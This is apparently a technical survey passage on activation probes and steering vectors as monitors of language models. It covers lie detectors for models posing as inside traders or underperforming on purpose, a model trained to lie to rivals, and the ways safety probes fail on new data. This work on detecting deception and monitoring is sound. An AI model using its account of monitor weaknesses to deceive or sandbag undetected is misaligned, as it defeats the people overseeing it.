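The probe scored well above its MedMCQA results on 84 unedited questions from an online forum, even though both the style and the source were new. Its AUROC on the forum questions was 0.695 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 on Llama-3-8B. A developer who saw only the drop from one exam to the other might have blamed the unfamiliar format and spent time reformatting questions.

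### A direction that the role-play probe missed

A probe can also fail on new data because several directions work on the training examples and the fit picks a poor one. Yoo and Skapars tested this by limiting which directions their role-play lie detector could use. They kept the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations vary most, then built a probe from a few of them, adding one at a time. At each step they tried every remaining component, refitting the weights on the role-play data each time, and kept the one that most improved AUROC on the new kind of lie.

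For the reports written by a model posing as an inside trader, the search selected about 15 components. The probe restricted to these components had an AUROC of 0.929, up from 0.706 for the unrestricted probe and close to the 0.936 of a probe trained directly on the reports. On deliberate underperformance, restricting the probe raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.832. The restricted and unrestricted probes both got their weights from role-play data, so that data contained a direction that worked on the reports. The unrestricted fit had combined it with features that worked only in role-play.

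Yoo and Skapars call these scores an upper bound on transfer because the search used labelled lies of the new kind. They measured each score on examples held back from the search, so it isn't inflated by memorizing individual reports. But the choice of components was still fitted to this kind of lie. Picking 15 components from 100 one at a time takes nearly 1,400 comparisons, all judged using the new labels. A developer facing an unknown kind of lie has no such labels, and one who had them could train a new probe instead.

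The right components are hard to find with simpler selection rules. Keeping the components with the highest variance worked only for the trader's confirmations, where the original probe already transferred well. Keeping those with the most weight in the role-play probe gave no improvement. Even ranking components by their weight in a probe trained on the new data gave worse results than guessing on deliberate underperformance. A component can separate honest from deceptive answers in both datasets but point the opposite way in one of them, and a probe with weights from role-play would then give it the wrong sign on the new data.

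Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no examples of the new lies. A language model read the role-play answers at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast and rated how well that contrast should generalize. A probe built from the 19 components that got the top rating in two rounds scored 0.881 on the trader's reports, closing 78% of the gap to 0.929. On deliberate underperformance it scored only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap there. All of these results come from one model and one training dataset.

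These results concern using only a few components, which is a different kind of simplicity from averaging. The difference in means gives weight to every component on which the class averages differ, including surface features such as an explicit "No." Selecting components can exclude such a feature completely, whatever method then sets the weights.

### Different encodings in different contexts

We have assumed so far that the model represents deception or falsehood in much the same way everywhere, and that a probe fails because it picks up something else. But the model might represent a false answer along one direction in arithmetic and another in biology. A probe could then avoid every spurious feature and still fail on a new subject, and neither recipe would help.

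In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets that cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two collections of trivia questions, but mostly failed between dissimilar ones. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5. When a penalty forced most of the weights to zero, most pairs of probes had less than 15% of their nonzero positions in common.

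The geometric evidence is weaker than it looks, because two probes can point in different directions and still give similar scores. Suppose the first entry of the activations has variance 100 and the second has variance 1. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but the first entry dominates both scores, so their correlation is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. Sparse probes can also mislead. If several entries carry the same information, the penalty keeps one more or less arbitrarily, so two probes can read the same signal from different entries.

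Ying and colleagues therefore compare probes with a measure that takes the covariance Σ of the test data into account:

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

The measure is the correlation between the scores that two probes assign to the test data. Across the pairs of domains tested, it accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. In Azizian and colleagues' data, ordinary similarity accounted for only 35%. The 98% is less surprising than it sounds, because a probe trained on the test domain ranks that domain's examples almost perfectly, so any probe with similar scores must also do well. We can use the measure to identify which probes agree, but not to explain why the others disagree.

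The transfer failures don't depend on how anyone measures angles. Azizian and colleagues tested whether broader training would fix them. Probes trained on six datasets still did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly, and the best weighted combination of the six separate probes did too. A more flexible design, which sends each input to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

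A probe trained on all seven datasets together, however, performed only slightly worse than the seven separate probes, and summing the separate probes' weights worked about as well. If the separate probes' directions are nearly at right angles, each one supplies the signal on its own dataset and adds only a little noise on the others. A single direction can therefore work on every dataset it was trained on without capturing anything general, and it would have no advantage on an eighth dataset.

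Ying and colleagues found that training a probe on all their domains at once restored good performance on sycophantic lying, and concluded that a general truth direction exists. But the training data included sycophantic lies, so a sum of separate directions could have produced the same result. Their better evidence for a general direction is that probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement, such as logical or fictional ones, worked on the other four. After they removed the general directions from the activations, they could still find directions that worked in one domain and did little better than chance in the others. The model seems to have both general and domain-specific directions, and a probe trained on one domain can mix them.

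Another comparison changes the language model but keeps the training statements the same. Probes trained on true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. They scored 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Because the statements were the same, a quirk in them can't easily explain the drop. The chat training probably changed how the models represent sycophantic answers.

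A probe's failure can also result from ambiguous labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. On trials with an ally, the true bit and the correct move are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could learn either. On trials with a rival, a probe that learned the bit would make the opposite prediction from one that learned the move.

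Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. Logistic regression fitted to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. It ranked them almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the correct move would. Logistic regression fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the truth was still readable from the activations, although the first result might have suggested that the model had learned to hide it.

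Neither changing the amount of fitting nor testing on familiar data can remove this ambiguity, because the labels for truth and for the correct move are identical on every ally trial. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes fitted to ally trials under different system prompts. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly under one of the prompts, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the rival trials.

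The remedy in this experiment required labelled lies. The probe fitted to both roles also had about twice as many training examples, so the ambiguity may not account for the whole gap. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of the prompt rather than a judgment by the model. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on the comparison task reached 1.000. This result is consistent with context-dependent encoding, although a different problem caused the original failure.

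Karlekar and colleagues built artificial data in which they knew the answer, to see how each cause affects the two recipes. They added a known signal to real GPT-2 activations, trained with a strong link between context and label, and tested with the link reversed. In one version the context was purely spurious, and in another the two contexts encoded the label along conflicting directions. The table includes the version of CARE that uses each example's true context and penalizes uneven errors across contexts.

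| Method | Context is purely spurious | Contexts encode the label in conflicting ways |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 83.5% | 30.3% |
| Logistic regression | 99.7% | 54.1% |
| CARE with known context | 99.7% | 96.4% |

Closer fitting almost completely solved the first problem. On the second, it raised accuracy only to near chance, because no single direction was right for both contexts. A monitor in that situation has to identify the context of each new example and apply a direction learned for it, which is impossible if nobody has labelled that context.

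## Intervention tests: directions that detect and directions that steer

Researchers can also test a direction by changing a model's activations along it and seeing how the model's behavior changes. If a direction encodes whether the model classifies a statement as true, pushing a false statement's activation along it should make the model classify that statement as true. The results can differ sharply from those of detection tests, because the direction that best detects a property is usually not the direction in which activations move when the property changes.

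### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they used linear classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, contrast two uses of such data. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates, which requires a *pattern* showing how strongly the signal appears at each sensor. A device that lets a paralyzed patient communicate only has to extract the patient's mental state accurately, so it needs *weights* that combine the sensors' readings into a score.

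Weights can be large where there is no signal. If two sensors pick up the same noise and only one picks up the signal, subtracting one reading from the other removes the noise, so a good classifier gives weight to both. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* therefore converts its decoder weights into patterns before interpreting them. The conversion, which comes from Haufe and colleagues, is

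a = Σₓw / var(s)

Here s = w·x is the classifier's score, var(s) is its variance, and Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, including the difference between the classes. Each entry of a is how much the corresponding sensor reading, or activation entry, typically changes when the score rises by 1.

For the probes compared here, the formula has a simple consequence. With equally large classes, Σₓ = Σ + θθᵀ/4, where Σ is the covariance within each class. Applying this to the covariance-corrected direction w = Σ⁻¹θ gives

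Σₓw = θ + θ(θ·Σ⁻¹θ)/4

Both terms point along θ, so the difference in means is the pattern that belongs to the corrected probe's weights. In the earlier tilt example, the corrected direction was about (1, −0.54), where the −0.54 served only to cancel the nuisance, and Σₓ is [1.61, 0.48; 0.48, 0.89]. Multiplying Σₓ by this direction gives (1.35, 0), and dividing by the variance of the score, 1.35, gives the pattern (1, 0), which is the direction of truth.

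This suggests detecting with the corrected direction and steering with the difference in means, θ. Adding θ to the average false statement's activation gives the average true statement's activation, while steering along the corrected direction also changes entries that don't vary with truth. But θ includes everything that differs between the labelled classes, including spurious features. It also doesn't show how the model's later layers will respond, so researchers have to test that directly.

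### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that influence a model's verdict. They gave Llama 2 the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. One group of activations that changed the verdict was at the end of the statement and its punctuation. They then shifted this group along each probe's direction.

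Every test prompt contained two labelled statements about the meanings of Spanish words and a third for the model to label. Let PD be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. For false statements pushed toward true, the *normalized indirect effect* is

(PD for false statements after the push − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

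A value of 0 means adding the direction had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones. Suppose that PD is 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones. An effect of 0.77 would raise the false ones to 0.27, so the model would tend to label them true. An effect of 0.13 would raise them only to −0.37. The reverse test subtracts the direction from true statements and uses the corresponding formula.

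Each cell in the table gives the effect of pushing false statements toward true, then the effect of pushing true statements toward false. None of the training sets contained Spanish words, so this is an out-of-distribution test of steering.

| Training text | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference in means, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Difference in means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
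| Cities and their negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

On the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means probe trained on city statements had about five times the effect of the logistic regression probe, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap was much smaller on the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression with city statements had a slightly larger effect averaged over the two tests. Logistic regression therefore does not always steer poorly.

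Part of the gap on the smaller model may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push to move the probe's score from its average on false statements to its average on true ones. For the difference in means, this push is θ. A push along any other direction w has length ‖θ‖cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and θ. In the tilt example, φ is 28 degrees and the push is 88% as long as θ. At 70 degrees, the push would be only 34% as long, and its component along θ would be 12% as long as θ. Testing pushes of equal length would show how much of the gap comes from direction.

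The last row of the table suggests that successful steering does not prove a direction represents truth. Its probes were trained on texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, rather than on factual statements. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, yet steering with the difference in means had an effect of 0.70 on the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because, for the Spanish statements, a statement's probability had a correlation of 0.95 with its truth. Steering along a direction for probability could therefore look like steering along one for truth.

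Better detection didn't guarantee better steering either. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on Spanish words, but it cut the effect of steering the 13B model with the difference-in-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26.

### Steering well while detecting badly

Karlekar and colleagues measured detection and steering together while changing the link between context and label. Their steering score compares two continuations of a prompt after the intervention. One fits the prompt's true label, such as "is" after a singular subject, and the other fits the opposite label, such as "are". They average each continuation's log probability over its tokens, subtract the opposite label's average from the true label's, average the differences over all prompts and take the exponential. A score of 4 means the true-label continuation is typically still four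 times as likely per token, while 0.25 means the opposite one is, so lower scores indicate better steering.

For the grammar task, they replaced each activation's component along the direction with the component from a matched sentence whose subject differed in grammatical number. For the harmful-prompt task, they set the component to a fixed value that pushed the model toward refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. They used the same value for every method on a given model, so the scaling problem in the truth experiment doesn't arise in the same way.

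The table shows two settings in which the test data reversed the link between context and label. Each cell gives detection accuracy, then the steering score. CARE, the researchers' method, fits a shared direction plus a remainder for each context.

| Task, model and layer | Difference in means | Logistic regression | CARE, shared direction | CARE, with remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 layer 10 | 6.0%, 0.31 | 19.2%, 27.8 | 84.5%, 11.2 | 85.9%, 3.71 |
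| Harmful prompts, Gemma-2B layer 10 | 44.0%, 0.044 | 46.5%, 0.81 | 81.5%, 0.010 | 43.4%, 0.006 |

On GPT-2, the worst detector, the difference in means, was the best steering direction. Steering with it made the wrong verb about three times as likely as the right one, while steering with the logistic regression direction left the right verb 28 times as likely as the wrong one. On Gemma-2B, the best steering direction came from CARE and was also a poor detector.

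The GPT-2 result probably comes from how averages combine features. The detection tests showed that the difference in means mixes grammatical number with sentence structure, and that structure dominates its scores. When the researchers push along the same direction, the number part still reaches the later layers that determine the verb. A direction that mixes in another feature can therefore detect poorly and still be usable for steering.

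Pushing the structural part may still have side effects. The steering score compares only two continuations, so it would miss any other change. Karlekar and colleagues also had a language model judge freely written responses for refusal and toxicity. Its judgments largely agreed with the steering scores, but they too covered only the intended behavior.

The difference in means had the best steering score in 11 of 30 settings, and one of the two forms of CARE had the best in the other 19. Some of the difference in means' failures were large. On Gemma-2B's grammar task with the link reversed, it scored 10.3 (lower is better), slightly worse than logistic regression's 9.18, while CARE with the remainder scored 1.13. This crude method therefore doesn't guarantee a working intervention, even when it beats logistic regression in most settings.

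Choosing a direction for its steering effect can also leave it useless as a detector. Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed differences in means at many layers and token positions and kept the one that most changed whether a model refused. Karlekar and colleagues tested this direction on the separate WildGuard prompts. Its steering score, where lower is better, was 0.016, compared with 0.018 for the ordinary difference in means, but its detection accuracy was exactly 50%. Half the prompts were harmful and half harmless, so a badly placed threshold that put them all in one class would also give 50%. Measuring AUROC would show whether the direction had any value for detection.

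### A worst-case argument for averages

EleutherAI's proof explains why the difference in means might steer reliably when nobody knows how the model uses its activations. Suppose the model computes its own version of a concept from its activations x as β·x + α, with β and α unknown. This version may differ from the developer's, for instance because the developer's labels contain human misconceptions. The proof assumes only that the model's score can predict those labels better than the best constant guess, under a loss that is convex and does not increase as a score moves toward the correct label, such as the logistic loss.

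Under these assumptions, β·θ must be positive. If it weren't, positive examples would score no higher on average than negative ones. Replacing every score with its class average wouldn't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Moving both class averages to the overall average wouldn't increase it either, because no positive example's score would fall and no negative example's score would rise. A constant guess would then do at least as well as the model's score, which contradicts the assumption.

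Conversely, any direction β with β·θ > 0 can beat a constant guess if we suitably rescale it and change the offset. Without further assumptions, the labels therefore rule out half of all possible directions but don't show which of the others the model uses.

Adding a vector u to an activation changes the model's score by β·u. If u points along θ, the change is positive for every possible β. If u deviates from θ at all, the change is negative for some possible β with a large enough component opposing the deviation. The difference in means, θ, is worst-case optimal in this sense. In the tilt example, θ = (2, 0), and β = (1, 3) is possible because β·θ = 2. With this β, a push of length 1 along θ raises the score by 1, while a push of the same length along the corrected direction, about (0.88, −0.47), lowers it by about 0.5.

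The result guarantees the sign of the effect but not a useful size, since β could be nearly at right angles to θ. It also gives full weight to values of β that a trained model may be unlikely to have. If a developer knew β, the best push of a given length would be along β itself. If the model in the tilt example has learned to read truth efficiently, so that β = (1, −0.54), a push along the corrected direction would raise the score 14% more than an equally long push along θ.

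The proof also assumes a single linear score, while a real edit passes through many nonlinear layers, and it uses the true class averages, which a developer has to estimate. Its generality is also a drawback. Every linear feature that predicts the labels better than a constant guess has a positive product with θ, so pushing along θ strengthens spurious features along with the intended concept. In a later post, EleutherAI reports a similar optimality result for erasing a concept instead of adding to it.

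### Directions learned by optimization

Logistic regression learns to classify activations, so its poor steering is weak evidence about directions that researchers optimize for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection, but prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. This is nearly the reverse of the GPT-2 result, where the averaged direction could steer but not detect.

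Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for each concept. It was competitive at both detection and steering, so fitting a direction doesn't require giving up one for the other. The benchmark's rankings are not final, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders, which learn large dictionaries of directions without concept labels, can outperform simple baselines. It tests them with concepts from Stack Exchange forums.

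More elaborate methods learn the steering vector from its effect on the model's output, or learn a function that produces a different vector for each context. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says such methods can achieve strong control but are more complex to train and have more settings to tune. Extra settings make it easier to overfit to one set of prompts, so gains on those prompts need to be confirmed on new ones.

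Karlekar and colleagues tested whether CARE's directions, which they learned by gradient descent, could steer on different data. On the WildGuard prompts, CARE's two forms had steering scores of 0.010 and 0.011, where lower is better, compared with 0.018 for the difference in means and 0.348 for logistic regression. CARE's fitted directions kept a small lead over the cruder difference in means on a new dataset, at least on this model.

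The researchers chose settings for both CARE and logistic regression partly by their steering scores on validation data, so selection alone doesn't explain CARE's advantage. Better detection didn't always bring better steering. When they penalized CARE for having a much higher error in its worst context than on average, the shared direction's validation accuracy rose from 84.5% to about 89%, but its steering score worsened from 1.29 to between 1.57 and 1.80.

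Image generation provides a counterexample to the crude recipe. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) steered a model that had no built-in way to request a particular object. They added a direction to its activations and used an image classifier to check whether the image showed the intended object.

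One experiment compared two directions for the kuvasz, a large white breed of dog. The crude one was the average activation for kuvasz images minus the average for all images. The learned one came from a method that fits a nonlinear classifier, finds the directions to which its output is most sensitive, gives those directions more weight and fits again. The classifier recognized a kuvasz in 30.5% of images made with the learned direction and 6.2% of those made with the crude one. The crude direction also produced many similar dogs standing in profile, while the learned direction gave more varied poses.

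This comparison covers only one class, the kuvasz, which was the hardest of the four ImageNet classes in their main experiment. Still, it contradicts the simple advice to steer along the pattern and detect with the weights. In a simplified Gaussian model, Wang and colleagues show that their learned direction follows a covariance-weighted difference between the classes, much like the corrected probe. The learned direction may have succeeded partly because an average over photographs includes their typical pose and composition, while the covariance correction gives less weight to features that vary widely within a class.

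### When averaged directions are unreliable

An averaged direction can also work on most examples and backfire on the rest. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between 250 pairs of activations, one with the answer that showed the behavior and one with the opposite answer. Braun then measured how the vector changed the model's preference between the two answers on 500 other questions.

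The average effect was in the intended direction, but it was in the opposite direction for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. An operator who saw only the average would miss many cases where the correction made the behavior worse.

Two measurements of the training activations predicted which behaviors would be hard to steer. The first is the cosine similarity between the individual differences and their average. If one pair differs by (1, 3) and another by (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each. The second is how far apart the two classes lie along the averaged direction, relative to their spread. Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and the classes overlapped little.

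A shortage of data doesn't explain most of the failures. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Some prompts made the vector stable after ten pairs, but no kind of prompt produced vectors that steered clearly better than the others. Vectors from different prompts could point in very different directions, with similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors.

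Braun concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for some behaviors. Part of the evidence comes from datasets that were hard to steer. Their classes overlapped along the averaged direction, but logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis still separated them almost completely. However, Braun measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers, few enough that a linear boundary could probably separate even random labels. Held-out activations would better test whether a behavior can be easy to detect but hard to steer.

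Another explanation for some of the failures, from Robertson and colleagues, is that many studies steer every behavior at the same layer, as Braun did at layer 13, and often with the same strength, although the best layer and strength vary by behavior. When Robertson and colleagues searched over both, they often found a single direction that worked. The search was harder, and its best result tended to be worse, for concepts whose activation differences pointed in different directions on different questions (the correlation between this variation and the best steering score was −0.46). Some behaviors remain hard to steer with one averaged vector even after tuning.

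Agreement between activation differences can also guide the search. Robertson and colleagues measured it at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, and used it to choose which layers to try. On average, the search then needed 39.8% fewer trials to reach 95% of the best score found. The vector is still a plain average, but its layer and strength are now optimized, so they can overfit to the prompts used in the search.

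## Larger probes and trained safety classifiers

Most of the tools compared so far are single directions. A monitor can also be a small neural network that reads activations, or a language model retrained to flag dangerous text. In most tests of probes, the larger ones don't lose the most accuracy on new data. We would expect the opposite if close fitting makes tools brittle, because larger probes have many more weights that can adapt to quirks of the training set. A probe's accuracy on new data usually depends more on its training data and how it combines information from different tokens than on how many weights it has.

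### From many tokens to one score

A prompt with n tokens gives a probe n activations, x₁ to xₙ, which it has to turn into one score. The simplest design averages the linear scores:

(1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe replaces w·xⱼ with the output of a small neural network. The version that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini has two layers of 100 units, so its first layer has 100 weights for every activation entry, while a linear probe has one. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative, which lets the probe respond to one feature only when another is present.

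An attention probe learns two vectors. One of them, v, scores each token, and the other, q, sets how much that score counts:

Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)

If q is zero, the formula weights every token equally and gives the plain average. The Gemini version first passes each activation through the small network, then adds up several of these weighted averages, each with its own q and v.

An invented example shows how the designs behave as prompts get longer. Suppose ten tokens express a harmful request and score 8 each, while all other tokens score −1. Suppose also that q·x is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the others, so each harmful token gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other token.

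| Prompt length | Plain average | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −0.91 | 4.40 | 8 |
| 100,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.87 | 8 |

The attention probe finds the request in the shorter prompt, but in the longer one the ordinary tokens outweigh it. Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. A compromise is to compute the attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighboring tokens and return the highest result.

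### Flexible probes on unseen datasets

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. To score a probe, they discarded the answers it rated most uncertain, a few at a time, and tracked how good the remaining answers were. A score of 1 means the best possible ranking, 0 means a ranking no better than random, and a negative score means a worse one.

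One of their experiments varied only the probe's design. Every probe read activations from a middle layer and was trained on 1,800 examples. The scores are averages over three question-answering datasets and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The last two columns give results for probes trained on nine other datasets and for probes trained only on summaries.

| Probe | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Summaries only |
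|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, two layers | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| MLP, four layers | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| MLP, five layers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Transformer, one layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Transformer, two layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact solution with ridge penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

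All the designs lost about half their score or more. Adding layers to the MLP made little difference, and the linear probe trained by gradient descent was about as robust as the MLPs. The linear probe scored 0.06 below the four-layer MLP on familiar data and 0.01 above it after training on summaries, but that lead is too small to matter.

The least robust probes were linear ones fitted by solving exactly for the best weights. Based on the theory for limited data, this may be because they fit noise. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries, so an exact solution can match all 1,800 training labels, including their noise, while gradient descent usually stops before then. The exact solutions were also the worst on familiar data, which points to estimation error. Linear probes fitted with a different procedure did well, so the simplicity of the linear form was not the problem.

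Other choices had larger effects that mostly did not show up in in-distribution scores. Averaging over the answer's tokens scored 0.58 in-distribution, compared with 0.57 for using only the last token. After training on summaries, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. Moving from a middle layer to the last one lowered the in-distribution score from 0.58 to 0.52 and the score after training on summaries from 0.25 to −0.05.

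The labels mattered too, especially for long answers. Stacey and colleagues tested Llama probes on medical questions and graded the answers in two ways. When the grades came from an automatic measure of factual consistency, the probes' score fell from 0.39 on familiar data to 0.04 after training on other datasets. When a language model graded the answers, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.31.

They also tested a tool that needed no fitting, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. On datasets with short answers, this tool scored 0.57 for Llama. The four-layer MLP beat it on familiar data, with 0.63, but scored only 0.46 when trained on other datasets. For Gemma, the unfitted tool beat the MLP both on familiar data (0.64 to 0.58) and when the MLP was trained on other datasets (0.64 to 0.35). On long answers, the unfitted tool was useless for both models, while the MLP did moderately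 well on familiar data (0.32) but fell to nearly zero when trained on other datasets. An unfitted tool can't pick up quirks of a training set, but it helps only where its one signal is informative.

*Latent Undertow* runs a leave-one-dataset-out test on probes that detect malicious prompts. A linear probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.998 in-distribution. The table shows results on the seven left-out datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. The first column is the average of the seven AUROCs, and the second is a single AUROC calculated from all the scores pooled together.

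| Probe | Average AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| MLP, average of all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 |
| Maximum, all tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 |

A linear probe that reads sixteen tokens instead of one closes nearly half of the attention probe's 0.104 lead over the simplest design, so flexibility doesn't explain the whole lead. Pooling the results changes the order, putting the sixteen-token linear probe first and the MLP last. The flexible probes ranked prompts well within each dataset, but their scores were on different scales across datasets. This would matter to an operator who uses one threshold for all traffic. The pooled figures may exaggerate the problem, because they combine scores from seven separately trained probes.

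The choice of left-out dataset affected the results more than the choice of probe did. On AgentDojo, which is almost entirely malicious prompts, the MLP classified 84.0% correctly and the last-token linear probe 21.7%. On BIPIA, a similar set, the MLP did worst, at 32.9%, and the linear probe got 40.4%. On SafeGuard, a mixed set, the linear probe did best, at 97.5%. All five designs flagged more than 97% of the harmless conversations in APIGen-MT, where an assistant uses software tools over several turns. The attention probe's first place is uncertain because the averages cover only seven datasets.

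Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found a similarly mixed ranking on a task unrelated to safety. Their probes estimate a language learner's level from an essay. They tested the probes on nine collections of essays in seven languages, leaving out one collection at a time. The scores measure agreement with the official grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the language model E5-Large, a linear regression probe fell from 0.640 to 0.520 and an MLP fell from 0.694 to 0.487, so the MLP went from scoring higher than the linear probe to scoring lower. On Qwen3-8B, the MLP stayed ahead, falling from 0.726 to 0.512 while the linear probe fell from 0.677 to 0.377.

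At each model's best layer, the ranking reversed on three of the seven models, the MLP stayed ahead on three, and the linear probe stayed ahead on one. But these figures use the best layer for each score separately, which favors lucky results. When scores are averaged over all layers, only the reversal on E5-Large remains, and the MLP leads on both kinds of data for four models. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also trained a baseline on only essay length, sentence length and word length. The probes' average lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 on familiar collections to 0.043 on new ones.

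### Detecting high-stakes conversations

Attention probes also worked well on real conversations after training on invented ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first examples relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations before writing messages in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

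The six test datasets include medical notes, mental health posts and conversations with chatbots. Three designs that use every token performed best, with small differences between them: a plain average, an attention probe, and a "softmax" probe that gives more weight to tokens with high scores. The researchers chose the attention probe because it did best on their development data, but the softmax probe did slightly better on the final test sets. The plain average did best with few training examples, which makes sense if an attention probe needs more data to estimate its extra weights. A probe that read only the last token did poorly throughout.

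The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on the new datasets. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The probe also remained sensitive to single words. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message with the word "emergency" removed.

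Training on examples from the new source improved the probes considerably. Adding just 32 helped, and with more the probes outperformed the best monitor that had only a prompt. The invented examples were still useful when 256 real ones were available. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may have done well partly because they learned its particular criteria for high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

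Probes that use more elaborate features don't always transfer as well as ordinary probes. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared ordinary probes on a version of GPT-4o with probes that read features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of directions. They trained the probes to detect harassment and violence in English and tested them on other languages. They also tested transfer between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four cases, the autoencoder probes did worse on the new data than ordinary probes with the same in-distribution score.

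The researchers also tried adding a question to the text, such as whether it contained violence, and probing the activations at the end of the question. These probes matched or outperformed ordinary probes in all four cases. The added question requires extra computation but gives the probe no additional weights to fit, because the language model itself extracts more of the relevant information.

### The Gemini probes

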